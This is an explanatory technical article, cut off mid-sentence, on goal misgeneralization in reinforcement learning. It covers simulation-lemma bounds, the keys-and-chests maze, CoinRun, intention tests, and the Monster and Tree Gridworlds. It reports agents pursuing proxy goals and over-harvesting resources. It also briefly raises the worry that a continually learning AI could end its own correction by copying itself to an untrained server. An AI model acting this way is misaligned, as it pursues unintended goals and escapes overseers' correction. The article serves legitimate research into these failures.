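The limit is known as the simulation lemma, after its original use in judging how far a simulated environment can mislead an agent about its return. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ bound the total absolute difference between the old and new next-state probabilities, from any state and under any policy. (If 1% of the probability moves from some next states to others, $\epsilon$ is 0.02, because the change counts once where probability leaves and once where it arrives.) With the reward unchanged, every policy satisfies

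$$\big|V^{R}(\pi; c') - V^{R}(\pi; c)\big| \leq \frac{\gamma\, \epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^{2}}$$

where the two returns start from the same state. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced this with the best bound possible. At each step, at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon/2$ of the probability that the two processes still share stays shared. After $t$ steps, they share at least $(1-\epsilon/2)^{t}$, and only the rest can produce a difference in reward. Adding up the discounted differences gives

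$$B = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible return is 100. If 0.1% of the probability moves at each step, the original bound is 9.9 and the improved one is 9.0. If 1% moves, the bounds are 99 and about 50. Even under the improved bound, a frozen policy could therefore lose about half of the maximum return after a change that looks small. Lobel and Parr show that this worst case can occur in an environment where the agent initially receives a reward of 1 at every step. After the change, each step carries a small chance of moving the agent to a state with no reward. Whether a change is small depends on how far ahead the agent's rewards lie.

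The loss is often far below the bound, because most changes don't affect every step. The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the change over the states and actions that the policy visits. If ice forms in a corridor that the agent never enters, the return of its frozen policy stays the same.

The lemma also limits regret. The policy's own return falls by at most $B$, and the best achievable return rises by at most $B$, so

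$$G^{R}(\pi; c') \leq G^{R}(\pi; c) + 2B$$

Lobel and Parr derive the case in which the policy was optimal before the change, so its regret was zero. The same argument covers a policy that learned to pursue a proxy. If the policy had little regret under the intended reward in training and stays frozen, that regret can't become large after a small enough change in the transition rule.

This guarantee doesn't cover extra keys. They don't change the transition rule, so $\epsilon$ is zero, but they put the agent in a different starting state. The lemma then guarantees only that each state has the same value as before under the same policy. The agent may never have seen a state with ten keys on the floor in training, and the value of that state could be anything.

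### An agent that replans for the proxy

A replanning agent finds the best policy for its proxy under the new dynamics. Its proxy return changes gradually because the simulation lemma also applies to the proxy reward. The best achievable proxy return can therefore change by at most $B$, but no such bound holds for the agent's intended return.

Suppose the agent can look for a key in one of two rooms. Only the left room contains a chest. The agent finds a key with probability 0.51 in the left room and 0.50 in the right, and if it finds one in the left room, it opens the chest. Discounting is negligible. The agent cares only about keys, so it goes left and opens a chest in 51% of episodes. Now suppose the chance of finding a key in the left room falls to 0.49.

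| | Chance of a key | Chance of opening a chest |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After, frozen policy | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| After, replanning for keys | 0.50 | 0 |

The frozen policy loses two percentage points. The replanning agent goes right, which is better for finding keys, and never opens a chest again. Someone who monitored only how many keys it found would see a drop from 0.51 to 0.50. The proxy's optimum has moved to a different corner of the polytope, where the intended reward is very low.

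*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives an example in which a treadmill runs against the agent. A reward of 10 lies beyond the treadmill, and a reward of 1 lies in the other direction. If the agent is slightly faster than the treadmill, it should go for the 10. If the treadmill speeds up a little, the agent can no longer get across and should turn around. This small change in speed causes an abrupt switch because it greatly changes the transition probabilities, and the best return drops from 10 to 1. In the two rooms, by contrast, the probabilities barely change, and the switch happens only because of a near-tie in the proxy.

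*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyzes such ties for changes in the reward instead of the dynamics. The optimal value changes smoothly with the reward, but the optimal policy can jump wherever two actions are equally good. Xu also proves that the jumps disappear if the agent gets a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularization, though the agent then performs somewhat worse. In the two-room example, a bonus with a weight of 0.1 would make the agent go left 52.5% of the time before the change and 47.5% afterwards. Its chance of opening a chest would fall from 0.27 to 0.23. This drop is much smaller than without the bonus, but the agent would open only about half as many chests before the change.

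Replanning can also work better than following a frozen policy. If someone locks the left room and moves its chest to the right room, the frozen policy keeps trying the locked door, while the agent that replans to get keys goes to the right room and opens the chest. Replanning makes an agent more robust when the proxy still leads to the intended reward, but it also lets the agent pursue the proxy effectively when the proxy no longer leads there.

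Trained agents don't fit fully into either category. A network's weights may stay fixed after training, but if the network observes the positions of the keys, the same weights can send the agent toward keys wherever they are. Its behavior can then resemble replanning even though it carries out no explicit search. Whether it still does this in a maze with more keys than it has ever seen depends on what the network learned, which has to be tested by experiment.

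## The keys-and-chests experiments

Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests maze in 2019 as an experiment of this kind. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) credits Barnett with the idea and reports the first agent trained on the maze. That paper is an early version of the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues, which renamed the failure "goal misgeneralization" and added the formal definition.

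### Barnett's proposal

Barnett's game has the same rules as the maze that Langosco and colleagues later built. The agent can carry any number of keys, and any key opens any chest. Chests don't block the way, and walking over one without a key does nothing.

Barnett wanted many more chests than keys in training. An agent on its way to the next key would then nearly always run into a chest, so it could earn a high reward by looking for keys, without seeking out chests. Training episodes would also be short enough that the agent almost never ran out of keys to look for. In the test, there would be many more keys than chests, and Barnett expected the agent to spend all its time collecting keys and earn nothing, much as people still crave calories that are no longer scarce.

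The plan included two other steps meant to make the result convincing. The first was to test the agent in a maze much larger than any in training, since an agent that could still find its way around would clearly be competent. The second was to compare it with two hard-coded agents, one following the best policy for collecting keys and the other the best policy for opening chests. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the wrong objective.

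One commenter doubted that the experiment would work if the agent could see the whole maze, because it could easily learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, a policy that does just as well when keys are plentiful. The commenter suggested giving the agent a memory and showing it only the 5-by-5 area around it, so that it has to explore. If it always passes a chest between one key and the next, picking up every key it sees doesn't reduce its reward in training. In the test, it would probably keep picking up keys instead of looking for chests, though the commenter guessed that it would still open any chest it came across.

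### What the trained agent did

Langosco and colleagues adapted their mazes from Heist, one of the Procgen games. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes the original game, in which a gem lies behind a series of colored locks and the agent has to find a key of the matching color for each. In the adapted game, the keys are interchangeable and each chest gives a separate reward, so there can be more keys than the agent can use.

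The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. Its network has no memory and receives one image at a time, so its actions depend only on the current image. Each image shows the whole maze, and the keys in the agent's inventory appear as icons in the top right corner.

In the test mazes, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it also tried to collect the icons in the inventory display, and spent the rest of the episode doing so while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

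The agent gathered surplus keys even when it could see the whole maze, a setting where the commenter had expected it to do well. A limited view might still make the problem worse, but the experiment didn't test this. Barnett's own prediction was too strong, since the agent opened some chests.

The evidence for all this is mostly descriptive. The paper doesn't report how many test episodes the researchers watched, how many keys the agent collected, how many chests it opened, or how often it chased the icons. The one relevant graph, in the appendix, shows the average return over the course of training, which is much lower in mazes with many keys than in mazes with many chests. The paper also doesn't report tests in a larger maze or a comparison with hard-coded agents.

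Without that comparison, the graph is hard to interpret, because the ratio of keys to chests doesn't determine how much reward is available. In a training maze with four keys and eight chests, a perfect agent opens four chests. It also opens four in a test maze with eight keys and four chests. In a test maze with four keys and two chests, it can open only two, so even its return would fall by half. Running a hard-coded chest opener in the same mazes would show how much of the drop was due to the trained agent's behavior.

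In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game on a small grid with two kinds of maze. One had three keys and ten chests, and the other had ten keys and three chests. They found the same kind of failure when mazes with many keys were rare in training.

### How much the extra keys cost

Koch and colleagues note that the surplus keys bring the agent no benefit and that collecting them lowers its discounted return. The size of this loss depends on the discount factor, which was 0.999 in their training. In the earlier example with ten keys, three chests and four steps for every pickup or opening, an agent that collected all the keys first lost 28% of its return at a discount factor of 0.99. At 0.999, the same detour costs only about 3%:

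$$1 - \frac{0.999^{44} + 0.999^{48} + 0.999^{52}}{0.999^{8} + 0.999^{16} + 0.999^{24}} \approx 0.03$$

If the graph in the appendix plots the plain sum of rewards, as such graphs usually do, a detour lowers the total only if the episode ends before the agent has opened every chest. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* gives a limit of 1,000 steps for Heist. If the adapted game kept a similar limit, an agent that collected the keys first would usually still have had time to open the chests.

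Delay alone therefore can't explain a much lower return. Either the test mazes offered less reward, or the agent left chests unopened, as it would if it chased icons. An agent that opens one of three chests and then spends the rest of the episode on the icons loses two-thirds of the available reward. Most of the measured shortfall may come from such episodes, and little of it from the detours for surplus keys that made the experiment well known.

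The harm was clearer in the same paper's experiment with CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end, and whenever it missed the coin, it got no reward for that level.

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and added a control in which the coin was invisible. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent's average reward was nearly the same as with a visible coin, so it must have been running into the coins by accident. The same control in the maze would be to hide the chests. The keys agent would probably do worse without visible chests because, according to the published description, it goes to the remaining chests once it has the keys.

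### Three explanations

There are at least three reasons an agent might pass a chest to get a key it doesn't need. It might value keys, in the sense that it would give up a chest, or at least time, to get one. It might be following a habit that worked in every training maze, such as "go to the nearest key and open any chest on the way". Or it might be unable to plan. Finding the best order to visit keys and chests is a hard routing problem, and an agent that trained with chests all around it had little practice finding distant ones.

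The third explanation is the easiest to test. Suppose the agent already holds enough keys for every chest, and a chest is two steps away while the nearest key is ten steps away. Opening the chest first takes hardly any planning, so if the agent still goes for the key, poor planning can't be the reason. Langosco and colleagues don't report any such trials. Their agent opened chests late in the episode, which suggests that it could find them, but they don't say how directly it went to them.

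The icons complicate the first explanation, because an agent that valued keys and understood the display would ignore icons of keys it already had. The agent seems to be attracted, at least in part, to anything on the screen that looks like a key. It had little reason to learn the difference between keys and icons during training, when keys were scarce and soon used up on chests, so the display can rarely have been full. In the test, the display filled up with more icons than the agent was used to.

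It is harder to tell whether the agent values keys or only has a habit of seeking them. Researchers could look for a consistent exchange rate, as Brown and Young did for colored objects. They could give the agent all the keys it needs, offer it a choice between a key and a chest at various distances, and estimate how many extra steps it will walk for the key. If the same rate predicted its choices in new mazes, it would be useful to describe the agent as valuing keys. A habit could also produce regular choices in familiar mazes, so the test mazes would have to differ a lot from the training mazes. A rate that held there would predict the agent's behavior whether it valued keys or only had a habit.

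Another approach is to examine the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm, PPO, trains it together with the policy. Langosco and colleagues did this for their CoinRun agent, using 950 images from various stages of the levels. The critic's estimate was highest near the wall at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

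When the wall was made permeable, the agent went straight through and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. If its policy had been aimed at what the critic rated highest, the agent would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. The critic had learned to predict reward at the wall, while the policy had learned to move right, so an agent's goal can't be reliably inferred from its critic alone.

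The paper has no such analysis of the keys agent. One could add a surplus key to an image and see whether the critic's estimate rises. An increase would mean that the critic predicts more reward from opening chests because of a key that can't open any. That would be an error about how useful keys are for getting reward, and it wouldn't show that the agent values keys for their own sake.

### Comparing agents with devices

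Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing agent and device explanations of behavior, an approach that comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). In that paper's gridworld, a device is a table that gives the next move for each combination of the last move and the kind of square straight ahead. An agent has a goal and takes one of the best moves toward it, apart from occasional errors.

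Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed path $\tau$, averaged over all devices, and let $M_g$ be its probability averaged over all the goals on a list and all error rates. If neither explanation is favored beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{M_g(\tau)}{M_g(\tau) + M_d(\tau)}$$

For a path of $T$ moves in which every move is one of the best for a given goal, averaging over the error rate leaves a simple formula. If $n_t$ moves are equally good at step $t$, the probability of the path for that goal is

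$$\frac{1}{T+1} \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{n_t}$$

Suppose a key lies five squares to the right and five squares up in open space, and the agent goes right five times and then up five times. For the first five moves, right and up are equally good, and after that up is the only good move. The formula gives $\tfrac{1}{11} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{5}$, or 1 in 352. If the key is one of four possible goals, its contribution to $M_g$ is a quarter of that, or 1 in 1,408.

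For devices, each situation contributes a factor that is large if the agent always does the same thing in it. With four possible moves, a situation that occurs $m$ times, in which move $i$ follows $m_i$ times, contributes

$$\frac{3!\; m_1!\, m_2!\, m_3!\, m_4!}{(m+3)!}$$

The first move, which has no predecessor, contributes 1/4. In the situation "just moved right, open square ahead", the agent goes right four times and then up once, which gives 1/280. In "just moved up, open square ahead", it goes up three times, which gives 1/20. The final step onto the key is a new situation and gives another 1/4. The product is 1/89,600, so the agent explanation is about 64 times as probable as the device explanation, and $P(\text{agent})$ is at least 0.98. Most of the difference comes from the turn, because the key's position explains why the agent turned where it did, while what was directly ahead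 of it does not.

Langosco and colleagues applied the method on a 20-by-20 grid. Their list of goals included every accessible square and the marked goal, wherever it was. The numbers in the two middle columns are negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
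| Goes to the training position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row shows the path of a policy whose goal has misgeneralized. Its difference of 15.9 corresponds to odds of about eight million to one in favor of an agent. But the researchers produced all of the paths in the table with simple rules, such as "take the shortest route to the old position", so none of the data comes from a trained network.

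The method would need some changes to work for the keys agent, because a list of target squares doesn't suit an agent that walks from one key to the next. Orseau and colleagues describe a version that lets the agent switch goals with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, but Langosco and colleagues left it out. Alternatively, the list could contain whole tasks, such as "collect keys" and "open chests". If the agent then repeatedly passed chests while holding keys, the probability of "collect keys" would rise.

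Even so, the result couldn't distinguish a value from a habit. The devices in this comparison react only to the square straight ahead, so they can't represent the rule "go to the nearest key". A policy that followed this rule without weighing anything would therefore be classified as an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network is purely reactive and can play well without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

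Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that the method is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same, whereas an agent that wanted to stop the water would act differently.

### Could the agent have done better?

Shah and colleagues require that the agent be capable of the intended task, which bears on whether the keys agent can plan. They judge capability by comparing how much further tuning the agent needs with how much training a new agent would need. For the maze, researchers could continue training the keys agent in mazes with many keys and train a second agent there from scratch. Suppose the second agent needed 200 million steps to learn to leave surplus keys alone. The keys agent probably already had the necessary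 skills if it needed one million steps, but probably didn't if it needed 150 million. The line between these cases isn't sharp, and the extra training might itself teach the agent to plan.

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent not perform the intended task well in the new context. Whether the keys agent meets this condition depends on the episode. One could reasonably say that it did the task well if it collected every key, then opened every chest and lost 3% of its discounted return, but it clearly did not if a deadline stopped it from opening any chests.

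Shah and colleagues chose examples in which the agent scores nearly optimally on some other nontrivial task. Barnett's hard-coded key collector would be the standard here, and the trained agent would meet the condition if it gathered keys about as fast. It fails the condition when it chases icons it can't collect, because it is then bad at collecting keys too. Those episodes look more like capability failures, even though an attraction to keys seems to cause them. If they account for most of the lost reward, the graph of returns is weak evidence of goal misgeneralization, and the written description of the detours is better evidence.

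### Guaranteeing the keys, or making them useless

The remaining tests change what keys do and check whether the agent's behavior changes too. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that leads to such a test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have removed its reason to act as it did. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow and wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth.

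In the simplest case, an agent follows policy $\pi$ and could have followed $\hat{\pi}$ instead. It intends an outcome $O$ of $\pi$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U \text{ with } O \text{ guaranteed}\big]$$

where $U$ is the agent's utility, and if the inequality fails without the guarantee. Suppose an agent that wants to open a chest spends four steps fetching a key and four more reaching the chest. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is $0.99^{8}$, or 0.92. If it went straight to the chest without a key, its return would be 0. But if someone guaranteed it a key, going straight to the chest would give $0.99^{4}$, or 0.96. So the agent intends to have a key, even though it wants the key only for the chest.

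Ward and colleagues want this result because they think an agent that intends an end also intends the means. For example, a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans and run the machine. So even if we found that the keys agent intends to get keys, we wouldn't know whether it wants them as a means or as an end.

An agent's utility is usually unknown, so they also give a version based on behavior, which involves guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the agent acts differently. They apply it to published CoinRun results. An agent trained with the coin in a fixed position still ran to the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. An agent trained with varied coin positions no longer headed for the end in that situation, so it did intend to get the coin.

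They don't discuss the keys maze, but the same test applies there. The agent could start out holding as many keys as there are chests. If it then ignored the keys on the floor, it had been collecting keys to have enough for the chests. If it kept collecting them, that couldn't be its only reason.

The display creates a practical problem because a full inventory adds a row of icons in the corner, which the agent might chase. The intervention would then have changed more than the number of keys the agent holds. Ward and colleagues had a similar problem with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. It translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user about explosives. A more natural explanation is that the added sentence made GPT-4 recognize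 what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm.

Kenton and colleagues' test does separate means from ends. It removes a variable's effects and then checks whether the agent still adapts to changes in how its actions influence that variable. In their example, a mouse chooses between two squares, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. Ice makes the mouse slip to the opposite square 25% of the time, so choosing right gets it the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. If the mouse slips 75% of the time instead, it should choose left. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

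In the maze, the corresponding change is to let chests open without keys. One would then move the keys. If the agent still changed its route to collect them, it would value keys for their own sake, and if it went straight to the chests, it had valued keys only as a means of opening them.

This works only if the agent has information about the change. The picture on the screen looks the same whether or not chests need keys, and the published agent has no memory, so it can't learn from a chest that opened without one. It would keep walking to the keys whether it pursued them for their own sake or as a means to open chests. Kenton and colleagues recognize the general problem. In their view, a trained policy with fixed weights usually isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. They define the agent as the policy together with the process that trained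 it.

The training process rewards only opened chests, so retraining with chests that didn't need keys would presumably produce a policy that ignored keys. That wouldn't tell us whether the original policy, trained in mazes where keys were scarce, treats keys as a means of opening chests or as an end in themselves.

A fairer test would need an agent that can recognize the change. For example, a lamp in the picture could light up whenever chests open without keys, and the agent could train with the lamp sometimes on and sometimes off, with keys scarce throughout. If the agent learned to ignore keys when the lamp was on but still gathered surplus keys when it was off, it wouldn't be attracted to keys under all conditions. Instead, it would be misjudging when extra keys are useful. However, training with a lamp might give the agent a different goal from the one that Langosco and colleagues'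 agent learned.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes two further objections to Kenton and colleagues' approach. One is that their algorithm is theoretical and researchers cannot apply it in practice. The other is that it requires distinguishing ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, without defining what makes something a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in one version but not the other. Someone who applied it to the maze would first have to decide whether "a chest needs a key" is a mechanism that can vary or a fixed part of the model, and whether the algorithm finds an agent could depend on that choice.

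## When the agent or its partners change the conditions

In the keys-and-chests experiment, the researchers supplied the extra keys. An agent can also cause such a change itself, by using up a resource or removing a threat. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a recommender system's choice of content can change what its users like or drive some of them away, leaving it with a different audience from the one it learned from.

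Krueger and colleagues worry mainly about algorithms that benefit from the shift. The agents in the gridworlds below instead lose reward because of changes they cause.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld, in which monsters chase an agent that earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, which earn no points. If a monster catches an agent that has a shield, the agent loses nothing and the encounter destroys both the monster and the shield.

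Each shield can destroy one monster, so if three monsters are left, the agent can use at most three shields. Once the last monster is gone, another shield is worth nothing, like a surplus key. The agent creates this surplus itself by destroying monsters with its shields, even if nobody adds more shields.

Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes and tested it on 200-step episodes. It collected shields early on, which made sense while there were monsters. After the monsters were gone, it still collected many shields along with the apples, even though it could see the whole grid. A second agent, trained on 100-step episodes, switched almost entirely to apples once the monsters were gone. The researchers averaged their results over 100 test episodes and also published videos of individual episodes.

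The longer test episodes can't be the whole explanation. If the monsters had survived, an episode of 200 steps would have been much like eight training episodes in a row. The second agent also coped with test episodes twice as long as any in its training. This was probably because its 100-step training episodes usually included some time without monsters, so it could learn that shields were then useless. One could check this by training an agent on 25-step episodes and starting some of them with no monsters.

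How much reward the agent loses by collecting extra shields depends on the detours it takes to reach them. If apples and shields are equally common and the agent always goes to whichever is nearer, about half of its trips earn no reward.

In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about these experiments, one of the researchers recalls that they wanted this failure from the start and had to adjust the environment quite a bit to get it. At first the agent ran away from the monsters, so the researchers made the monsters faster than the agent. In another version the agent wandered about without planning its path, perhaps because the apples and shields were so densely packed that planning hardly helped. The result shows that an agent can keep collecting a means it no longer needs, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen in an environment that nobody had tuned to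 produce it.

### Felling the last tree

Tree Gridworld began as a version of Monster Gridworld for an agent that never stops learning. According to the same post, the researchers couldn't find an algorithm that learned to collect shields in that setting, so they removed the shields, which left a simpler problem.

The agent lives on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees, and it earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. New trees appear at random empty squares, but more slowly when few trees are left. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), a project to rebuild the environment, gives the original rule. With $n$ trees standing, and $n$ below 10, the probability of a new tree at each step is

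$$r(n) = \max\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\, \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\right)$$

where $r_{\min} = 10^{-6}$, $r_{\max} = 0.3$ and $n_{\max} = 10$. These values give the following waiting times:

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.137 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

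In the long run, the agent can't chop trees faster than they grow. If it keeps nine trees standing, it can chop one about every 3.5 steps. Keeping only one reduces this rate by 70%, but if the agent chops the last tree, it has to wait a million steps on average for another. The best policy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce, and above all to spare the last one.

Nobody resets the grid, and there is no separate test phase. At first the agent is bad at chopping, so the forest stays healthy. As its skill improves, chopping faster keeps increasing its reward. Eventually it chops so fast that hardly any trees are left, and its reward stays very low for a long time. The trees finally grow back, and the agent learns to chop sustainably.

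Shah and colleagues didn't release the code. The 2024 project rebuilt the game with more elaborate graphics and got an agent to start learning in it, but had not yet tried to reproduce the deforestation.

### When getting better makes things worse

A smaller example shows how the same strategy can go from best to ruinous as the agent's skill improves. Suppose a forest has room for 12 trees and starts full. Each season the agent chops some trees, and then every two remaining trees produce one new tree, up to the limit of 12. The agent's skill determines how many trees it can chop in a season, and the seasons go on indefinitely.

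| Most trees the agent can chop per season | Total after 20 seasons at full speed | Total after 20 seasons with a limit of 4 per season |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 18 | 80 |
| 6 | 16 | 80 |
| 12 | 12 | 80 |

An agent that chops four trees leaves eight, which produce four new ones, so the forest is full again by the next season. An agent that chops five leaves seven, which produce only three. If it keeps chopping at full speed, it gets five trees in each of the first three seasons, three in the fourth, and none after that. A one-quarter increase in the agent's skill therefore reduces its total harvest by more than three quarters.

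Until the agent can chop five trees, its experience fits the rules "chop as many as possible" and "chop no more than will grow back" equally well. Every improvement so far has raised its reward, so the agent can't tell from experience that the next one could lower it, unless it can work out how regrowth depends on the trees it leaves.

"Chop as fast as possible" can also be written as a reward function, such as a penalty of 1 per step for every tree still standing. The best policy for this proxy clears the forest and keeps it clear. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify contexts by what happens when an agent pursues the proxy perfectly, so with this proxy Tree Gridworld counts as a distinguishing context from the first step. But the difference between the proxy and the intended reward doesn't show while the agent is still bad at pursuing the proxy.

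Whether clearing the forest is a mistake depends on the discount factor per season, $\gamma$. In the small example, an agent that can chop all 12 trees at once gets 12 points immediately. Chopping four per season forever is worth $4/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 12 only if $\gamma$ is above 2/3. With a lower $\gamma$, clearing the forest would earn more than the steady harvest under the reward the designers chose, and any problem with the missing trees would come from the designers' discounting.

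In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) observed a similar rise and fall in a game where agents gather apples. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, but if the agents strip an area bare, none grow back there for the rest of the episode. Groups of agents did well at the start of training, when they moved at random and ate whatever they bumped into. After about 900 episodes, they had become so efficient that the apples ran out partway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

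They recovered after about 1,500 episodes because the agents learned to hit one another with a beam when apples were scarce. The beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps, so fewer agents harvested at any one time and the apples lasted.

An apple that one agent leaves on the tree may go to another, so harvesting as fast as possible can be the best policy for each agent's own reward. The group's collapse therefore isn't necessarily goal misgeneralization. The better comparison for Tree Gridworld is the experiment in which Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone on a small map. It learned a nearly optimal, sustainable policy, and its returns rose steadily. The agent got a fresh supply of apples in every episode, so it could strip the map and still learn from the mistake in the next one.

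### Is this just learning?

One can object that the tree agent was simply learning by trial and error, and fairly successfully. It chopped too much once, earned little, and did better afterwards.

Shah and colleagues reply that the line between training and testing isn't essential, because at any moment one can treat everything the agent has experienced so far as its training and the present as its test. The reply works but is too broad on its own, since it would count every early mistake of an agent that learns as it goes as a failed test. The deforestation differs from such a mistake because the agent chops skillfully while it ruins its own supply of trees.

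The case is stronger if $r_{\min}$ is 0 instead of one in a million, because a cleared forest then never grows back. While at least one tree stands, the chance of regrowth is at least 0.087 under either setting, so the two environments are identical and the agent can't learn anything that distinguishes them. After the last tree falls, the agent recovers after a long wait if the minimum is one in a million, but if it is 0, the agent never earns reward again, however much it learns, because there is nothing left to chop. So the later recovery can't be what makes the earlier behavior harmless.

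Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that this is a general weakness of learning by trial and error. Most algorithms with a proven limit on regret essentially try every possible behavior, and the proof is little use if one of them does permanent damage. Their own algorithm lets the agent ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar states. They prove that both its total regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the time it spends acting, so it asks for help less and less often. A tree agent with such a mentor could learn to spare the last tree without first felling it.

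The post about the experiments extends the worry to an AI system that continues to learn while in use. Such a system might end its own correction, for example by starting a copy of itself on a server where no training takes place.

A version of the objection that is harder to answer is that the agent may have had the right goal but a wrong belief. Suppose it wanted as many trees as possible over the long run but assumed that new trees appear at a constant rate, however many are standing. It would then also chop at full speed. Its experience would support that assumption as long as the forest stayed nearly full, since the chance of regrowth is almost the same with nine trees as with eight. This mistake is closer to a capability failure, and the published behavior fits either a wrong goal or a wrong belief. Monster Gridworld is clearer because an agent can see that there are no monsters on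 the grid without predicting anything subtle, although it might still fail to learn that none will return.

Shah and colleagues test capability by how much further training the agent needs. That test is hard to apply here because the tree agent may have spent most of its long recovery waiting for trees to grow back. It would be fairer to copy the agent just before the collapse, put it in fresh forests, restore them whenever they run out, and measure how much experience it needs to learn restraint.

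An agent with more foresight might avoid the problem. There is some evidence for this from language models, which have read about overfishing and don't have to discover it. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) put copies of the same model in charge of a simulated fishery and let them decide each month how much to catch. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 caught less than half of the fish in the first month, and the stock lasted the full 12 months. GPT-4o-mini and the Llama and Qwen models typically caught more than 70% in the first month, and the fishery collapsed within two months. Foresight seems to help, but some models overfished even though they could presumably have explained why it was a mistake.

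It may also not be enough when several agents share a resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents draw electricity from a common reserve that deteriorates if they take more than it can renew. Each aims to keep its own supply running, and none is instructed to protect the reserve. The paper calls the resulting overuse self-defeating, since each agent needs the reserve later, and attributes it to a failure of coordination. So, as with the apples, the cause need not be a proxy goal.

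### The same rules, different states

The regrowth rule in Tree Gridworld stays the same throughout, as do the rules for shields and monsters. The dynamics change only in the looser sense, as they do with the extra keys in the mazes. In all three environments, the agent reaches states that were rare or absent in its earlier experience, and in those states the proxy no longer leads to the intended reward.

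Because the rules stay the same, designers wouldn't find the problem by comparing the environment's code before and after deployment, or by checking for new objects or outside interference. They would have to find out what conditions the agent's own success creates, for instance by letting some training episodes run until the monsters are dead or the trees are nearly gone. This is easy in a simulator, but in a real forest that doesn't grow back, the agent can reach the point where the trees are nearly gone only once.

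### Following the wrong partner

In the colored-spheres environment, by contrast, the partner's behavior changes, which for the follower amounts to a new transition rule. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained the agent to learn from watching others, as they describe in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. The misgeneralization was a by-product that nobody designed, as Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) note in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*.

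The agent gets 1 point for each sphere it visits in the right order and loses 1 point for each sphere it visits out of order. The right order is different in each episode, and its reverse is also correct. With five spheres, an order picked at random is right one time in 12. During training, a scripted bot visits the spheres in the right order. The bot sometimes disappears, so the agent has to remember the route.

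Copying the bot was almost the only way to learn the task. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), the published version of the work, reports that an agent trained without a bot learned to avoid the spheres and scored zero.

How well copying pays depends entirely on the partner. If a fraction $q$ of the partner's visits are correct, an agent that copies all of them earns about

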